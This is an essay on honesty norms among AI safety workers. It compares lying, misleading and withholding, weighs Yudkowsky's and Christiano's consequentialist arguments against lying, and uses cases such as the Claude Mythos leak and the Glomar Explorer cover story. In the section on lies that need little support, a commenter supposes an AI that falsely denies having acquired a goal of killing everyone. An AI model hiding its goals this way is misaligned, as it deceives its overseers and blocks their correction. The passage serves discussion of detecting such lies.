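# Meta-honesty, refusals to confirm or deny, and honesty norms in AI safety work

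## What are lying, misleading and keeping a secret, and why do AI safety workers keep secrets?

Honesty norms in AI safety work are the rules about lying, misleading and keeping secrets that people follow while trying to stop artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of these people hold themselves to a stricter standard on lying than most workplaces require. They also have many secrets to keep, from software flaws that criminals could exploit to worries that a colleague shared in private. Writers in and around the field have proposed several ways to keep secrets while staying honest. One is never to say anything you believe is false, however much good the lie might do. Another, known on the web forum LessWrong as meta-honesty, is to be honest about when you would lie. Some people also refuse to answer certain questions every time, so that a refusal reveals nothing. These approaches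 depend on the differences between lying, misleading and keeping a secret, which everyday speech tends to blur.

### Four answers to a journalist

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) has been testing an unreleased model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A journalist calls and asks whether the lab has a model that can do this.

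Suppose she answers, "No, we have nothing like that." This is a lie, because she believes the statement is false and wants the journalist to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), breaks the traditional definition into four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Philosophers dispute these conditions, but the definition is clear enough to work with. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied, though what he said was true. If the researcher had misread her results and thought the model was harmless, her "no" would be false but not a lie. If she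 believes her answer is false, she has lied even if the journalist doesn't believe her.

Now suppose she says, "We tested every model we sell for exactly that, and none of them could do it." Every word is true. But the journalist asked about all the lab's models, and she chose the words "we sell" so that he would go away thinking no such model exists. She has misled him, which means causing a false belief on purpose, by any means, true statements included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a domestic example. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is so, and leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a remark like Mary's a palter. Misleading doesn't even need words: someone can pack a suitcase in plain view to make a thief think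 the house will be empty. It does have to succeed, though, which lying does not. (Many philosophers would say "deceive" here, and let "mislead" cover accidents as well.)

Or she might say, "I don't talk about models we haven't released." This is withholding, which means leaving him uninformed without trying to give him a false belief. On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie just by keeping quiet. But silence can sometimes count as a statement. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror named Eric Luis Meza stayed silent and kept his hand down in response to questions. The court took that as answering no and found him guilty of perjury. Silence can also mislead. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces a passage in which Ellin counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. So if the researcher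 knows that this journalist takes anything short of "yes" as "no", and is counting on it, she is no longer merely withholding.

Finally, she could tell him everything: "Yes. We found it last week, and this is how it got in." This would be honest, but the journalist's readers will include people who want to break into networks, and her answer would give them instructions. She could instead confirm that the lab has such a model but decline to explain how it works.

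### Known and hidden secrets

The halfway answer keeps a secret while admitting that there is one. *Toward a Taxonomy of Secrets*, an article in the journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, defines a secret very broadly, as any information that one person or organisation wants to prevent another from knowing. Sometimes the keeper also wants to hide that the information exists. The abilities of the lab's unreleased model are a known secret if the journalist knows that the model exists but can't find out what it does, and a hidden secret if he doesn't know that there is anything to ask about.

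In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen calls these two kinds of secret "shallow" and "deep" and applies them to governments. A secret is shallow if citizens know that an agency is holding back photographs of detainee abuse but don't know what the photographs show. It is deep if they have no idea that the agency has any such photographs. Pozen takes the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who in 1988 applied it to dealings between private parties. For example, an employee who has heard that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance can decide whether to try to find out what people said there, but one who hasn't heard about the meeting can't, however vigilant she is. This is why Scheppele thought deep secrets presumptively unjust, though they aren't always sinister, as with a surprise birthday party.

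Pozen treats deep and shallow secrets as the ends of a scale. How deep a secret is depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

Something close to the imaginary phone call took place in March 2026. Anthropic, a frontier lab, had left a draft blog post and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. The draft announced a model called Claude Mythos and described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) printed the company's replies to questions from a *Fortune* reporter. A spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic was testing a general-purpose model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and was being deliberate about how to release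 it. The printed replies did not discuss the draft's forecast of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. This is the halfway answer, but it had much less room to mislead anyone because the reporter already had the draft.

The secret was only partly hidden before the leak. Some early customers were already trying the model, and people who follow the industry generally assume that a lab is training its next one. The secret probably belonged somewhere in the middle of Pozen's scale.

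### The rationalist community

Much of the argument about honesty in AI safety comes from the rationalist community, a loose network around the online forum LessWrong. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum in 2009 to help people reason better and hold more accurate beliefs, and part of the AI safety field grew from it. Metz (2025) notes in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* that members of the community were talking about the risks of AI years before ChatGPT appeared.

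Such a group would care about lying because its members try to work out what is true by pooling evidence and arguments, much of it in public posts. If a member gets a false report from someone she trusts, she will reason from it, and others will reason from what she writes. The ideal of honesty can be very demanding. LessWrong's entry on refusing to confirm or deny things recommends the practice as a way to conceal information while keeping "a code of total honesty".

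The community also asks outsiders to believe startling claims. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public note. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Duncan 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). Readers cannot directly check what people inside a lab believe. Duncan, who is hostile to the rationalists, thinks their history matters because people who came out of the community are now asking for public trust.

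They ask for it from influential positions. The same newspaper article by Metz, as extracted in The Living Library, lists prominent people influenced by rationalist philosophy, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who by then led safety work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Being influenced by a philosophy is a weaker tie than belonging to a community, and this community has no clear boundary. Coxon had a closer tie, since Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* places his formative years in London's rationalist subculture. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, has hired people who had already spent years around AI safety circles. Companies, labs and think tanks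 that share the movement's aims have also received hundreds of millions of dollars through it, according to the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community*.

The person who writes a safety report, the outsider who checks it and the official who reads it may well have friends in common. They may also have picked up the same ideas about honesty and know one another's secrets.

### What safety workers keep secret, and for whom

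The researcher who won't discuss the unreleased model is protecting somebody, and whom she protects depends on the kind of secret she is keeping. Safety workers keep roughly six kinds.

Hazardous findings are knowledge that would help someone do harm, and software flaws are the clearest example. When Anthropic described the hacking abilities of Mythos in April 2026, it wrote that it was limited in what it could report because over 99% of the flaws it had found still had no fix. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 suspected flaws in 680 open-source projects to their maintainers and knew of fixes for 629. Keeping the others secret protects people who run the software.

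Anthropic keeps these findings as known secrets by publishing a ledger with a hash of each one, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the written details. There is no practicable way to work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match it. At first, outsiders see only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity after sending its report to the maintainers, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the waiting period ends. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published, so readers have to trust the company about it.

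Insights that speed up AI are a more awkward case. A researcher who studies why a model fails at long tasks in order to make it safer may also discover how to make it more capable. The essay *What just happened?* goes further and argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted "alignment research", the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, towards boosting capabilities. If faster progress is dangerous, keeping insights that speed up AI secret protects the public, but it also protects the lab's lead over its competitors.

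Security details include how a lab guards the files that make up a trained model and how it monitors its own AI systems for misbehaviour. Keeping these details secret protects the lab from thieves and protects anyone a thief might use a stolen model against.

Secrecy about unreleased models also has mixed motives. The leaked Mythos draft proposed giving organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. Judging by its format, the draft was also part of a planned product launch, and companies like to choose their launch dates for commercial reasons.

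Colleagues may confide a doubt about a project, an illness, or a plan to resign. Keeping these secrets protects the colleague, sometimes from the employer. One of the files that Anthropic exposed by mistake had a title describing an employee's "parental leave", a matter unrelated to AI that the employee presumably didn't want strangers to read about.

AI safety workers keep their employer's business information secret too, such as its customers, prices, contracts and strategy. The exposed files also held plans for an invitation-only retreat where European chief executives would try out unreleased Claude capabilities. Keeping such information secret mainly protects the company.

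In practice, the same rule can cover both secrets that protect a company and secrets that protect the public. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, requires them to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they may cut passages from the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

### Taking their word for it

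Insiders also sometimes disagree about whom a secret serves. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he did it. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, but OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the information in question.

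Regulators are in a similar position. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) justifies reporting partly as a way for the government to monitor and respond to dangerous new capabilities. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. But the developer writes the report and is usually the one who knows what happened.

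Outside evaluators help to some extent because they can review evidence that the public can't see. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence from the companies. It wrote a private report for each company and a public version. The companies had no editorial control over the public version, but they could decide which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose in it. Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR about the evidence it can't disclose.

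Colleagues, regulators and the public have to rely on the word of AI safety workers who are known to withhold information. If a researcher tells a journalist that the lab has found nothing dangerous, the journalist has to decide how much to trust that statement, because the researcher would have good reasons to keep quiet if the lab had found something.

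## Why keep a rule against lying when a lie seems to do more good?

The researcher on the phone could end the conversation with a lie. If the journalist believes that her lab has no such model, he will drop the story, thieves will have one less reason to go after the lab's files, and software companies may get a few more weeks to fix flaws in their products. Nobody seems to lose much. People who think lying is simply wrong need no further reason to refuse. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who have both written at length on this question, start out as consequentialists, judging acts by their results, and both end up with something close to a rule against lying.

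### Why a good reason to lie is weak evidence

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, began with revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are morally better than the people in power, but who are corrupted by power themselves after they take over. He argued that they never planned this, but inherited the tendency from ancestors who felt righteous while seeking power, used it for their own benefit once they had it, and so had more children. His general premise is that people sometimes do something because they believe it serves the group, when the tendency to do it evolved because it benefits the individual.

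The next premise is that nobody can feel this bias at work. To someone with this kind of bias, which Yudkowsky calls running on "corrupted hardware", the self-serving plan looks like the plan that would help everyone. So she will think "I should lie here, for everyone's sake" in many cases where the lie would do harm, as well as in cases where it would do good. The more often she thinks this in the harmful cases, the less it helps her work out which kind of case she is in.

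Yudkowsky concludes that people should forbid themselves from doing what the bias would lead them to do. His example is a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He prefers "would benefit" to "would seem to benefit" because people could answer the second version by saying that in this case the benefit is real.

This is still consequentialism, applied to choosing how to make decisions. Yudkowsky imagines minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they help themselves. They would need a rule to act anyway, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. The case for the rule therefore depends on which way human judgement errs, and how badly.

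That post is about power and murder. Yudkowsky discussed lying six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions*. An ethical injunction is a rule that you keep even when you conclude that breaking it would do more good. People had been urging him to lie about the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, to win more support. A lie like that benefits the liar, so a self-serving bias would favor it. But he also gives a reason for injunctions that doesn't depend on selfishness. Some kinds of act are "black-swan bets", which may go well several times and then end in disaster for a reason the person never considered. He thinks lies carry this risk, partly because a liar has to keep protecting the lie from every truth that might expose it.

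### Putting numbers on it

Neither post gives figures, but it is easy to invent some. Suppose that when people conclude that they should lie for the greater good, they are right one time in five. A justified lie gains 10 units of good, an unjustified one costs 20, and not lying counts as zero. Acting on one's own judgement then yields, per case:

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14

Someone who refuses every such lie misses some real gains but does much better overall than if she trusted her own judgement. With these gains and losses, trusting her judgement would be better only if she were right more than two times in three.

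The result depends on how often she is right, how much good a good lie does and how much harm a bad one does. If a good lie gained more than 80 units, lying would do more good than harm on average even if she were right only one time in five. This is awkward for people who think that AI could kill everyone, because they will assign a very large gain to preventing it. High stakes may also make a mistaken lie more harmful and the liar's judgement worse, but these effects may not be large enough to offset that gain.

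Rare disasters, or black swans, also change the calculation. On the figures above, a much better judge, who is right four times in five, gains 4 units per lie. Now suppose that one in forty of her unjustified lies does 1,000 units of harm instead of 20. The average harm from an unjustified lie rises to 44.5 units, and she loses about 1 unit per lie. She would still believe she was gaining 4, because the disasters aren't in her model.

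The "one time in five" figure is the least supported input. In another post from the same month, Yudkowsky appealed to history, writing that he knew of many people who had benefited themselves by lying and killing for a supposed greater good, but couldn't think offhand of one who had then achieved that good. Readers offered Augustus, Cyrus and the American revolutionaries as counterexamples. One of them added that people stop regarding ruthless acts as wrongdoing when they turn out well, so the successes aren't counted. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a fair point. The historical record therefore gives rather uncertain support for a low figure, and most of the examples concern seizing power, which is rather different from misinforming a journalist.

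The researcher could redo the calculation with her bias included and lie only if the lie still came out ahead, but on the original figures, this second check would have to stop seven out of eight bad lies, while letting through every good one, just to break even. Yudkowsky doubts that it can, because the same brain does the checking. He also noticed that people who rethink their ethics seem always to move "toward lenience, never to be more strict". If they were correcting honest mistakes, some of them should have found that their old rules were too lax, as he says he did. This is decent evidence of bias, although people who become stricter have less reason to argue with him, so he is less likely to hear from them.

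### What a warning is worth

A lie today also affects what people will make of the researcher's statements later. Suppose that next year she warns the public about a danger. Before hearing her, a listener gives the danger a probability of 0.3. She always warns if the danger is real. If it isn't, she warns anyway with probability *q*, perhaps because she thinks that a scare would do some good. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the listener's belief after her warning should be:

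0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

The top line counts the cases in which the danger is real and she warns of it. The bottom line adds the cases in which she warns and there is nothing there. The same formula works for a listener who starts out much more sceptical:

| Chance of a warning when there is no danger (*q*) | Belief after the warning, starting from 0.3 | Belief after the warning, starting from 0.01 |
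|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The right-hand column is closer to Jacob Coxon's position when he published his resignation note. A claim as startling as his loses most of its power to persuade if readers even slightly suspect that the speaker would make it whether or not it was true.

High stakes make this worse. Suppose people know that the researcher would never lie over something small but would lie to save the world. Her *q* is then close to zero for a software flaw and high for a catastrophe, so they will believe her about the flaw and doubt her about the catastrophe. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion in *Prices or Bindings?* (21 October 2008), arguing that your words become "the whistling of the wind" if others can guess that you would lie when the fate of the world is at stake.

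Reassurances lose value in the same way. Suppose the researcher would deny a real danger half the time, and always says "we found nothing" when there is no danger. A listener who initially put the probability of danger at 0.3 should still put it at about 0.18 after hearing her say "we found nothing".

But *q* is the listener's estimate, so an honest person doesn't get this benefit unless people know she is honest, and a skilful liar may be wrongly trusted for years. Honest mistakes count towards *q* too. A researcher who never lies but mistakenly raises the alarm in one harmless case out of ten will still leave the listener's confidence at 0.81.

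### Christiano's test

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) weighs the consequences of each option as usual, but pretends that picking an option causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it. Even a skilful liar who used this method would decide as though she couldn't hide anything.

Suppose a friend has told you a secret, and you could do 5 units of good by passing it on. By an ordinary calculation, you might decide to do it. Under Christiano's test, you imagine that your friend knew beforehand that you would pass it on. She would then never have told you, and you would have lost whatever her confidence was worth, say 8 units. So you keep the secret, even though she has already told you. A forerunner of this idea appears in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (Christiano, 2013), which defines the right act as the one that would have the best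 results if the theory recommended it.

Christiano recommends deciding as if your choice were public, even when it isn't. He argues that people base their expectations of you on your past behaviour, your reputation, the behaviour of people like you, their guesses about how you think, and your face. Each of these has some connection with how you really decide, and together they account for everything people expect of you. Pretending that your choice is public is a quick way to add up these connections. Some of them count as reasons only if you accept updateless decision theory, under which you should follow the policy that would have looked best before you learned what situation you were in. Christiano accepts the theory and grants that readers may not.

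He also thinks that a low chance of being caught protects a cheat less than one would expect. If Alice has a 5% chance of noticing Bob's bad behaviour instead of a 50% chance, she will notice it a tenth as often, so each observation should shift her opinion of him about ten times as far. Bob's expected loss is then the same in both cases. A reader objected that people seldom know how likely a cheat was to get away with it, so they can't adjust their reactions so precisely. That seems right, and the factor of ten is best treated as a rough upper limit, though most people do think worse of someone who cheats when he feels safe.

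Christiano's rule differs from a flat ban on lying. He finds firm rules too demanding, because the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also finds them too weak, because an ally who does only what he literally promised is not much more useful than one with no scruples. He makes an exception for secrets, and will "probably lie" if answering a question with "I don't think I should answer that" would give one away.

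The researcher may well be in that position. But Christiano's own test requires her to imagine that every journalist knows she says "no" in such cases. They would then learn about as much from her "no" as from a refusal to comment. It would keep the secret, but anyone who understood her policy wouldn't be persuaded that there was no model.

Six years later Christiano still broadly endorsed the essay, but he had come to think that his earlier attempts to squeeze ordinary moral norms into a consequentialist justification involved "some motivated cognition", or reasoning that bends towards the conclusion one wants. His admission supports Yudkowsky's argument.

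### The murderer at the door

The usual objection to any rule against lying comes from Immanuel Kant's 1797 essay. A murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend is inside. Kant held that you may not lie to him. Korsgaard, in *The Right to Lie* (1986), states most readers' complaint that Kant's moral philosophy seems to leave us powerless against evil.

Kant argued that a right to lie would threaten the possibility of contracts and so wrong humanity in general. In *Bidding farewell to Kant's murderer at the door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), Jens Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate" and notes that another scholar, Michaelis, had presented it in 1750. Korsgaard offers Kantians a better reply, which *Lying, Deception and Kant* summarises. A murderer at your door who hides his purpose assumes that you don't suspect him, so he won't expect a lie. Your lie would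 work even if everybody lied to such murderers, so it passes Kant's test of whether everyone could act as you do. But this reply doesn't justify lying to a Gestapo officer who asks about fugitives in the attic, because he makes no secret of what he wants.

The consequentialist arguments more easily allow a lie to the officer. The householder gains nothing by lying to him and may die for it, so self-serving bias can't explain why the lie seems right. The lie also does little harm to the householder's credibility, except with people who hunt fugitives. Neither argument supports a rule without exceptions, and in *Ethical Injunctions* Yudkowsky doubts whether he can endorse one. He recalls Knut Haukelid, a Norwegian saboteur who boarded a ferry during the Second World War to sink Germany's supply of heavy water, which it needed for its nuclear programme. When the watchman found Haukelid and his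 companions, Haukelid said that they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman let them be. Haukelid thought about warning him, decided that it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky can't bring himself to condemn this, though he adds that Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway. Even the exception he chose may therefore have done little good. Ten years later, in *Meta-Honesty*, he accepted lying to Nazis about fugitives and proposed that people be open about such exceptions.

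Christiano's test has more trouble here. In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman asks what the test implies for a family hiding Anne Frank among Nazi neighbours, who would think much worse of the family if they knew. Christiano replied that the family need only imagine the neighbours learning that it would act subversively if it disagreed with the regime, not that it is hiding anyone. Hoffman answers that letting people believe this was also dangerous under the Nazis, because such regimes punish people merely for having principles of their own. He thinks that the neighbours' disappointment should carry almost no moral weight, and that anyone using a test that counts it will give in to any gang violent enough to demand it. This is a serious gap, because anyone who considers what everybody would think of her has to decide whose opinion counts, and the test gives no way to decide.

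Hoffman wants people to train the habit of informing others accurately, without working out each time which words would serve their ends. A householder with that habit might slam the door on the murderer, shout or fight. Hoffman wouldn't mind if a lie occurred to the householder, but he wouldn't want him to become someone to whom lies come easily.

Little of this would justify the researcher in lying to the journalist. The journalist isn't trying to kill anyone, and the lie would spare the researcher and her employer some trouble, so it is again the kind of lie that a biased judge would favour.

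### Rules with a price

Once a rule has exceptions, people may begin to keep it only while it is convenient. *Prices or Bindings?* by Yudkowsky mentions an economist who sold bagels in offices by leaving out a basket and a cash box. People paid for about 89% of the bagels, and those on the executive floors stole more than others. Haukelid gave up his ethics to end the Nazi nuclear programme, whereas some people give up theirs for less than a bagel. One could try to require a greater benefit before breaking a rule, but Yudkowsky would like some rules to be kept whatever the benefit of breaking them.

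Yudkowsky's model is the Catholic confessional. A man confesses that he has killed six people and plans to kill more. Yudkowsky thinks the priest should not turn him in, because without the seal of the confessional the killer would never have come and the priest could not have tried to talk him out of it. The killer stays away from psychiatrists because he knows that one might be tempted to break confidence just this once. Yudkowsky then imagines someone confessing a plan to wipe out humanity with a home-made germ, and says it isn't obvious that the listener should break the promise of secrecy even then. He compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. Here, the listener has already benefited from the other person's trust.

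This is hard to accept. The priest's silence does good only if talking prevents more murders than reporting would, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence on that. With all of humanity at stake, one failed conversation outweighs any number of successful ones. The post is also hard to reconcile with the one from the day before, in which he doubted whether he could endorse absolute injunctions. Here he writes that if he had no ethics he would hold to "even with the world at stake", he would have none at all.

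The two positions are closer if what matters is when the exceptions are made. *Ethical Injunctions* warns against waiting until you are really tempted and then trying to work out whether you are smarter than your ethics. A priest who announced in advance that he would report planned murders would still have a firm rule, though a narrower one, and killers could decide whether to talk to him. If he instead reported whoever he felt like reporting, he would have no real rule. In the LessWrong thread *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?*, one commenter similarly refuses to add "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid" to every promise, because it would weaken oaths too much. The commenter would rather accept that people who make stupid promises face bad choices later.

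### Whether a consequentialist can mean it

Even a firm rule against lying may not reassure a listener who knows why the speaker keeps it. The essay *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) describes two transplant surgeons in a city that is short of organs. Neither would ever kill a patient for organs, Andrew because he finds murder abhorrent and Bob because he has concluded that the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would prefer Andrew, since Bob could become a murderer through a single mistake in his reasoning or, worse, by correctly seeing that nobody would find out. Bob wants patients, so he has a consequentialist reason to become more like Andrew. Likewise, a person who wants others to trust her word has a consequentialist reason to become someone who finds lying itself abhorrent.

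Readers asked why Bob shouldn't just pretend. One answer was that people talk about their moral views and read one another fairly well, so they tend to notice a pretence. Someone who abhors lying will probably get angry when she catches a liar, while Bob might show only measured disapproval. But another reader thought Bob could be just as outraged, given how much harm such surgeons would do.

The harder problem is how Bob could change. Someone who sees that they would benefit from believing in God can't start believing for that reason, and Bob may find it just as hard to start abhorring something because abhorrence is good for business. He can still want to change without contradicting himself. Chappell, a philosopher, separates the attitudes that a moral theory counts as fitting from the attitudes that it would be best to have, and a consequentialist can aim for the second kind when the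 two differ. Bob may therefore try to change, but the distinction doesn't explain how. He might also make things worse. *The dangers of a little knowledge* warns against knowing enough to see that a guardrail is illusory but not enough to stay safe without it.

Yudkowsky's kind of injunction requires less of Bob. He only has to believe that when he finds himself persuaded that lying or killing would be for the best, he has probably made a mistake. A consequentialist can sincerely believe this without thinking that lying or killing is wrong in itself, because it is a belief about how reliable his own brain is. But Bob could lose that belief. If he has a run of good decisions and starts to think that his judgement is better than most people's, he will have less and less reason to keep the rule, and his patients won't necessarily know, so they would still be safer with Andrew.

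## Does one lie lead to more lies?

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for never lying was that a liar has to protect the lie from every truth that might expose it. He explained this more fully in two other posts from 2008. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, he imagines telling a geologist that a pebble came from the beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist might know at once that it didn't, because it is the wrong sort of rock or the sea hasn't worn it enough. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know enough about pebbles to guess what would give him away. His point is that facts leave traces in other facts, and a liar usually knows about only some of those traces.

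When somebody asks about one of these traces, the liar may have to lie again. In Yudkowsky's example, a man says he was on a business trip. His questioner asks what it was about, so he says he was negotiating with a major client and can't discuss it. The questioner is pleased that the company trusts him with such work and wants to call and thank his boss, so the man has to claim that the boss is out of the office.

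In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky argues that people who protect a lie for long enough will move from denying facts to denying general principles. To argue plausibly that somebody designed human beings, a creationist would have to lie about the retina, the brain and the chemistry of proteins. It is easier to lie about the theory of evolution, which connects these facts, and then about what scientists mean by "theory". The creationist is then attacking the rules other people would use to show he is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks self-deception works the same way. A man who wants to believe there is a dragon in his garage may say, when a friend asks for evidence, that beliefs about dragons don't need any. If he has to defend that claim too, he may end up denying that beliefs need evidence at all.

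This argument contains three claims: people detect lies, lies need other lies to support them, and lying damages the liar's own reasoning. One can be true without the others. A lie that needed no support can still be discovered, and someone can keep up an elaborate story for years without losing track of what is true.

### How likely is anyone to notice?

Suppose that a lie leaves *n* traces, and that the chance of somebody noticing any particular one is *c*. The chance that it escapes notice is 1 − *c*. If the traces are independent, so that noticing one makes it no more likely that anyone will notice another, the chance that they all escape notice is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. The chance of detection is therefore:

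1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

If a lie leaves 20 traces and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A liar who had thought of only three of the 20 would underestimate the risk at 14%. Yudkowsky claims only that many lies are less safe than the liar believes, not that all lies come out.

But traces are seldom independent, because people often notice few of them until they become suspicious, and then notice many. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anybody becomes suspicious, and a suspicious person has a 50% chance of noticing each trace. The average chance per trace is still 5%, but the chance of detection drops to about 10%, whether the lie leaves 20 traces or 200, because 90% of the time nobody is looking.

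People also notice odd things and think no more about them. If it takes two traces to expose the lie, 20 independent traces give a 26% chance of exposure, compared with 64% if one is enough. But supporting lies leave traces of their own. If they double the number of traces to 40, and one is enough, the chance rises to 87%. One stolen document can also reveal everything at once, however well the liar has hidden the rest.

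### Lies that need little support

Several readers of *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated how hard it is to lie well. One wrote that many lies go undetected because people don't care. Another extended Walter Scott's lines about the tangled web we weave when we first practise to deceive, adding that with a bit more practice we get quite good at it.

Their objection is strongest for small lies that are close to the truth and hard to check. A liar can change one detail that only she knows and otherwise behave as an honest person would if that detail were true. She has very little to remember and probably nothing to explain. One commenter gave the example of an AI that falsely denies having acquired a goal that involves killing everyone, and saw no way to catch this lie from its traces until the AI began to act on the goal.

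Even the pebble turned out to be a doubtful example. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky imagined passing off a driveway pebble as a beach pebble, but a geologist told him that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so nobody could tell the difference. He counted this in his favour because he hadn't known it about pebbles, but it also means the lie would have worked.

Some secrets that safety workers keep are like the driveway pebble. Suppose a colleague has told the researcher in confidence that he is thinking of resigning, and a manager asks her whether he seems settled. She could say "yes, as far as I know" and almost certainly get away with it, because only two people know about the conversation. She could lie just as safely about what gave her the idea for an experiment, or how worried she was last month. The entanglement argument gives her hardly any reason to be honest in these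 cases. Her reasons would have to be that her judgement about when to lie is biased, or that there is value in being someone who doesn't lie.

The unreleased model is much harder to lie about. Many people at the lab know what it can do, and so may some early customers. If the lab is using it to find software flaws, the people who maintain that software are receiving reports. A draft announcement may be stored where strangers can find it, as one was at Anthropic. If the researcher tells the journalist that the lab has no such model, her colleagues will have to say the same when he calls them, and somebody will need another explanation for the flaw reports. The lab will expose the lie itself if it ever releases the model. Lying about a particular software flaw is also risky, because anyone else who examines the code may find the flaw.

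### The mining ship

In 1974 the CIA was trying to hide a bigger project. It wanted to use a giant claw to lift a Soviet submarine that had sunk in the Pacific with its nuclear missiles in 1968 and lay more than three miles down. The ship carrying the claw would have to stay in one place for weeks, where the Soviet navy could see it. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the agency approached the billionaire Howard Hughes, who agreed to pose as the owner of a deep-sea mining vessel, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. The ship was supposedly going to collect manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the seabed.

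The CIA chose this story carefully. It had considered saying that Hughes was looking for Spanish treasure, but worried that this would attract too much attention, according to HuffPost's *The CIA and the Sea*. Hughes's company was privately owned and had no shareholders, as Marine Technology Magazine (2025) points out, so fewer people could demand to know where the money was going. The story was also very close to the truth for such a large lie. The nodules were real, and the historian Ingulstad told Norwegian SciTech News (2024) that American companies such as the copper producer Kennecott had been looking into seabed mining for several years. In 1979 the same ship took part in a real mining test, according to the National Oceanography Centre (2026).

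The cover story still needed a lot of support. The CIA paid for research into whether seabed mining could make money, ran workshops through proxies and drummed up press coverage, according to Southern Fried Science's *The Glomar Explorer*. The people building the ship needed a story too. Milgrom (2020), in *Submerged*, recounts that Chuck Cannon, a naval architect who worked on the hull, heard that Hughes wanted to mine manganese. People who could see that the project was hiding something got a false secret to keep. Outside/In's *The Trojan Seahorse* tells of a designer whose boss called him in to tell him the ship's secret, which was that it would mine the seabed.

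The story was meant for the Soviets, but it misled many other people, including non-Soviet scientists at the workshops. Diplomats were negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea at the time, and according to Southern Fried Science, seabed mining was central to their talks although no such industry existed. It isn't clear how much the CIA caused this, and Ingulstad thinks the industry was starting to look feasible anyway.

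Many people doubted that manganese could pay for such an expensive ship, according to an article that GeoGarage (2022) republished. They had noticed a sign of the lie, but nothing in the CIA's account suggests that their doubts had any effect. Soviet ships watched much of the recovery and didn't interfere.

The cover story failed because of a burglary. In June 1974, just before the ship sailed, thieves broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and stole a document connecting Hughes with the CIA and the ship. The CIA asked the FBI to help recover it, the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police, and by autumn the search had started rumours among journalists. William Colby, the director of the CIA, persuaded them not to publish for a while. The *Los Angeles Times* published part of the story on 7 February 1975, and Jack Anderson broadcast the truth nationally on 18 March. Part of the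 submarine had broken off and sunk during the lift, and after the broadcast the White House cancelled a second mission to recover it. By late June a Soviet ship was guarding the site.

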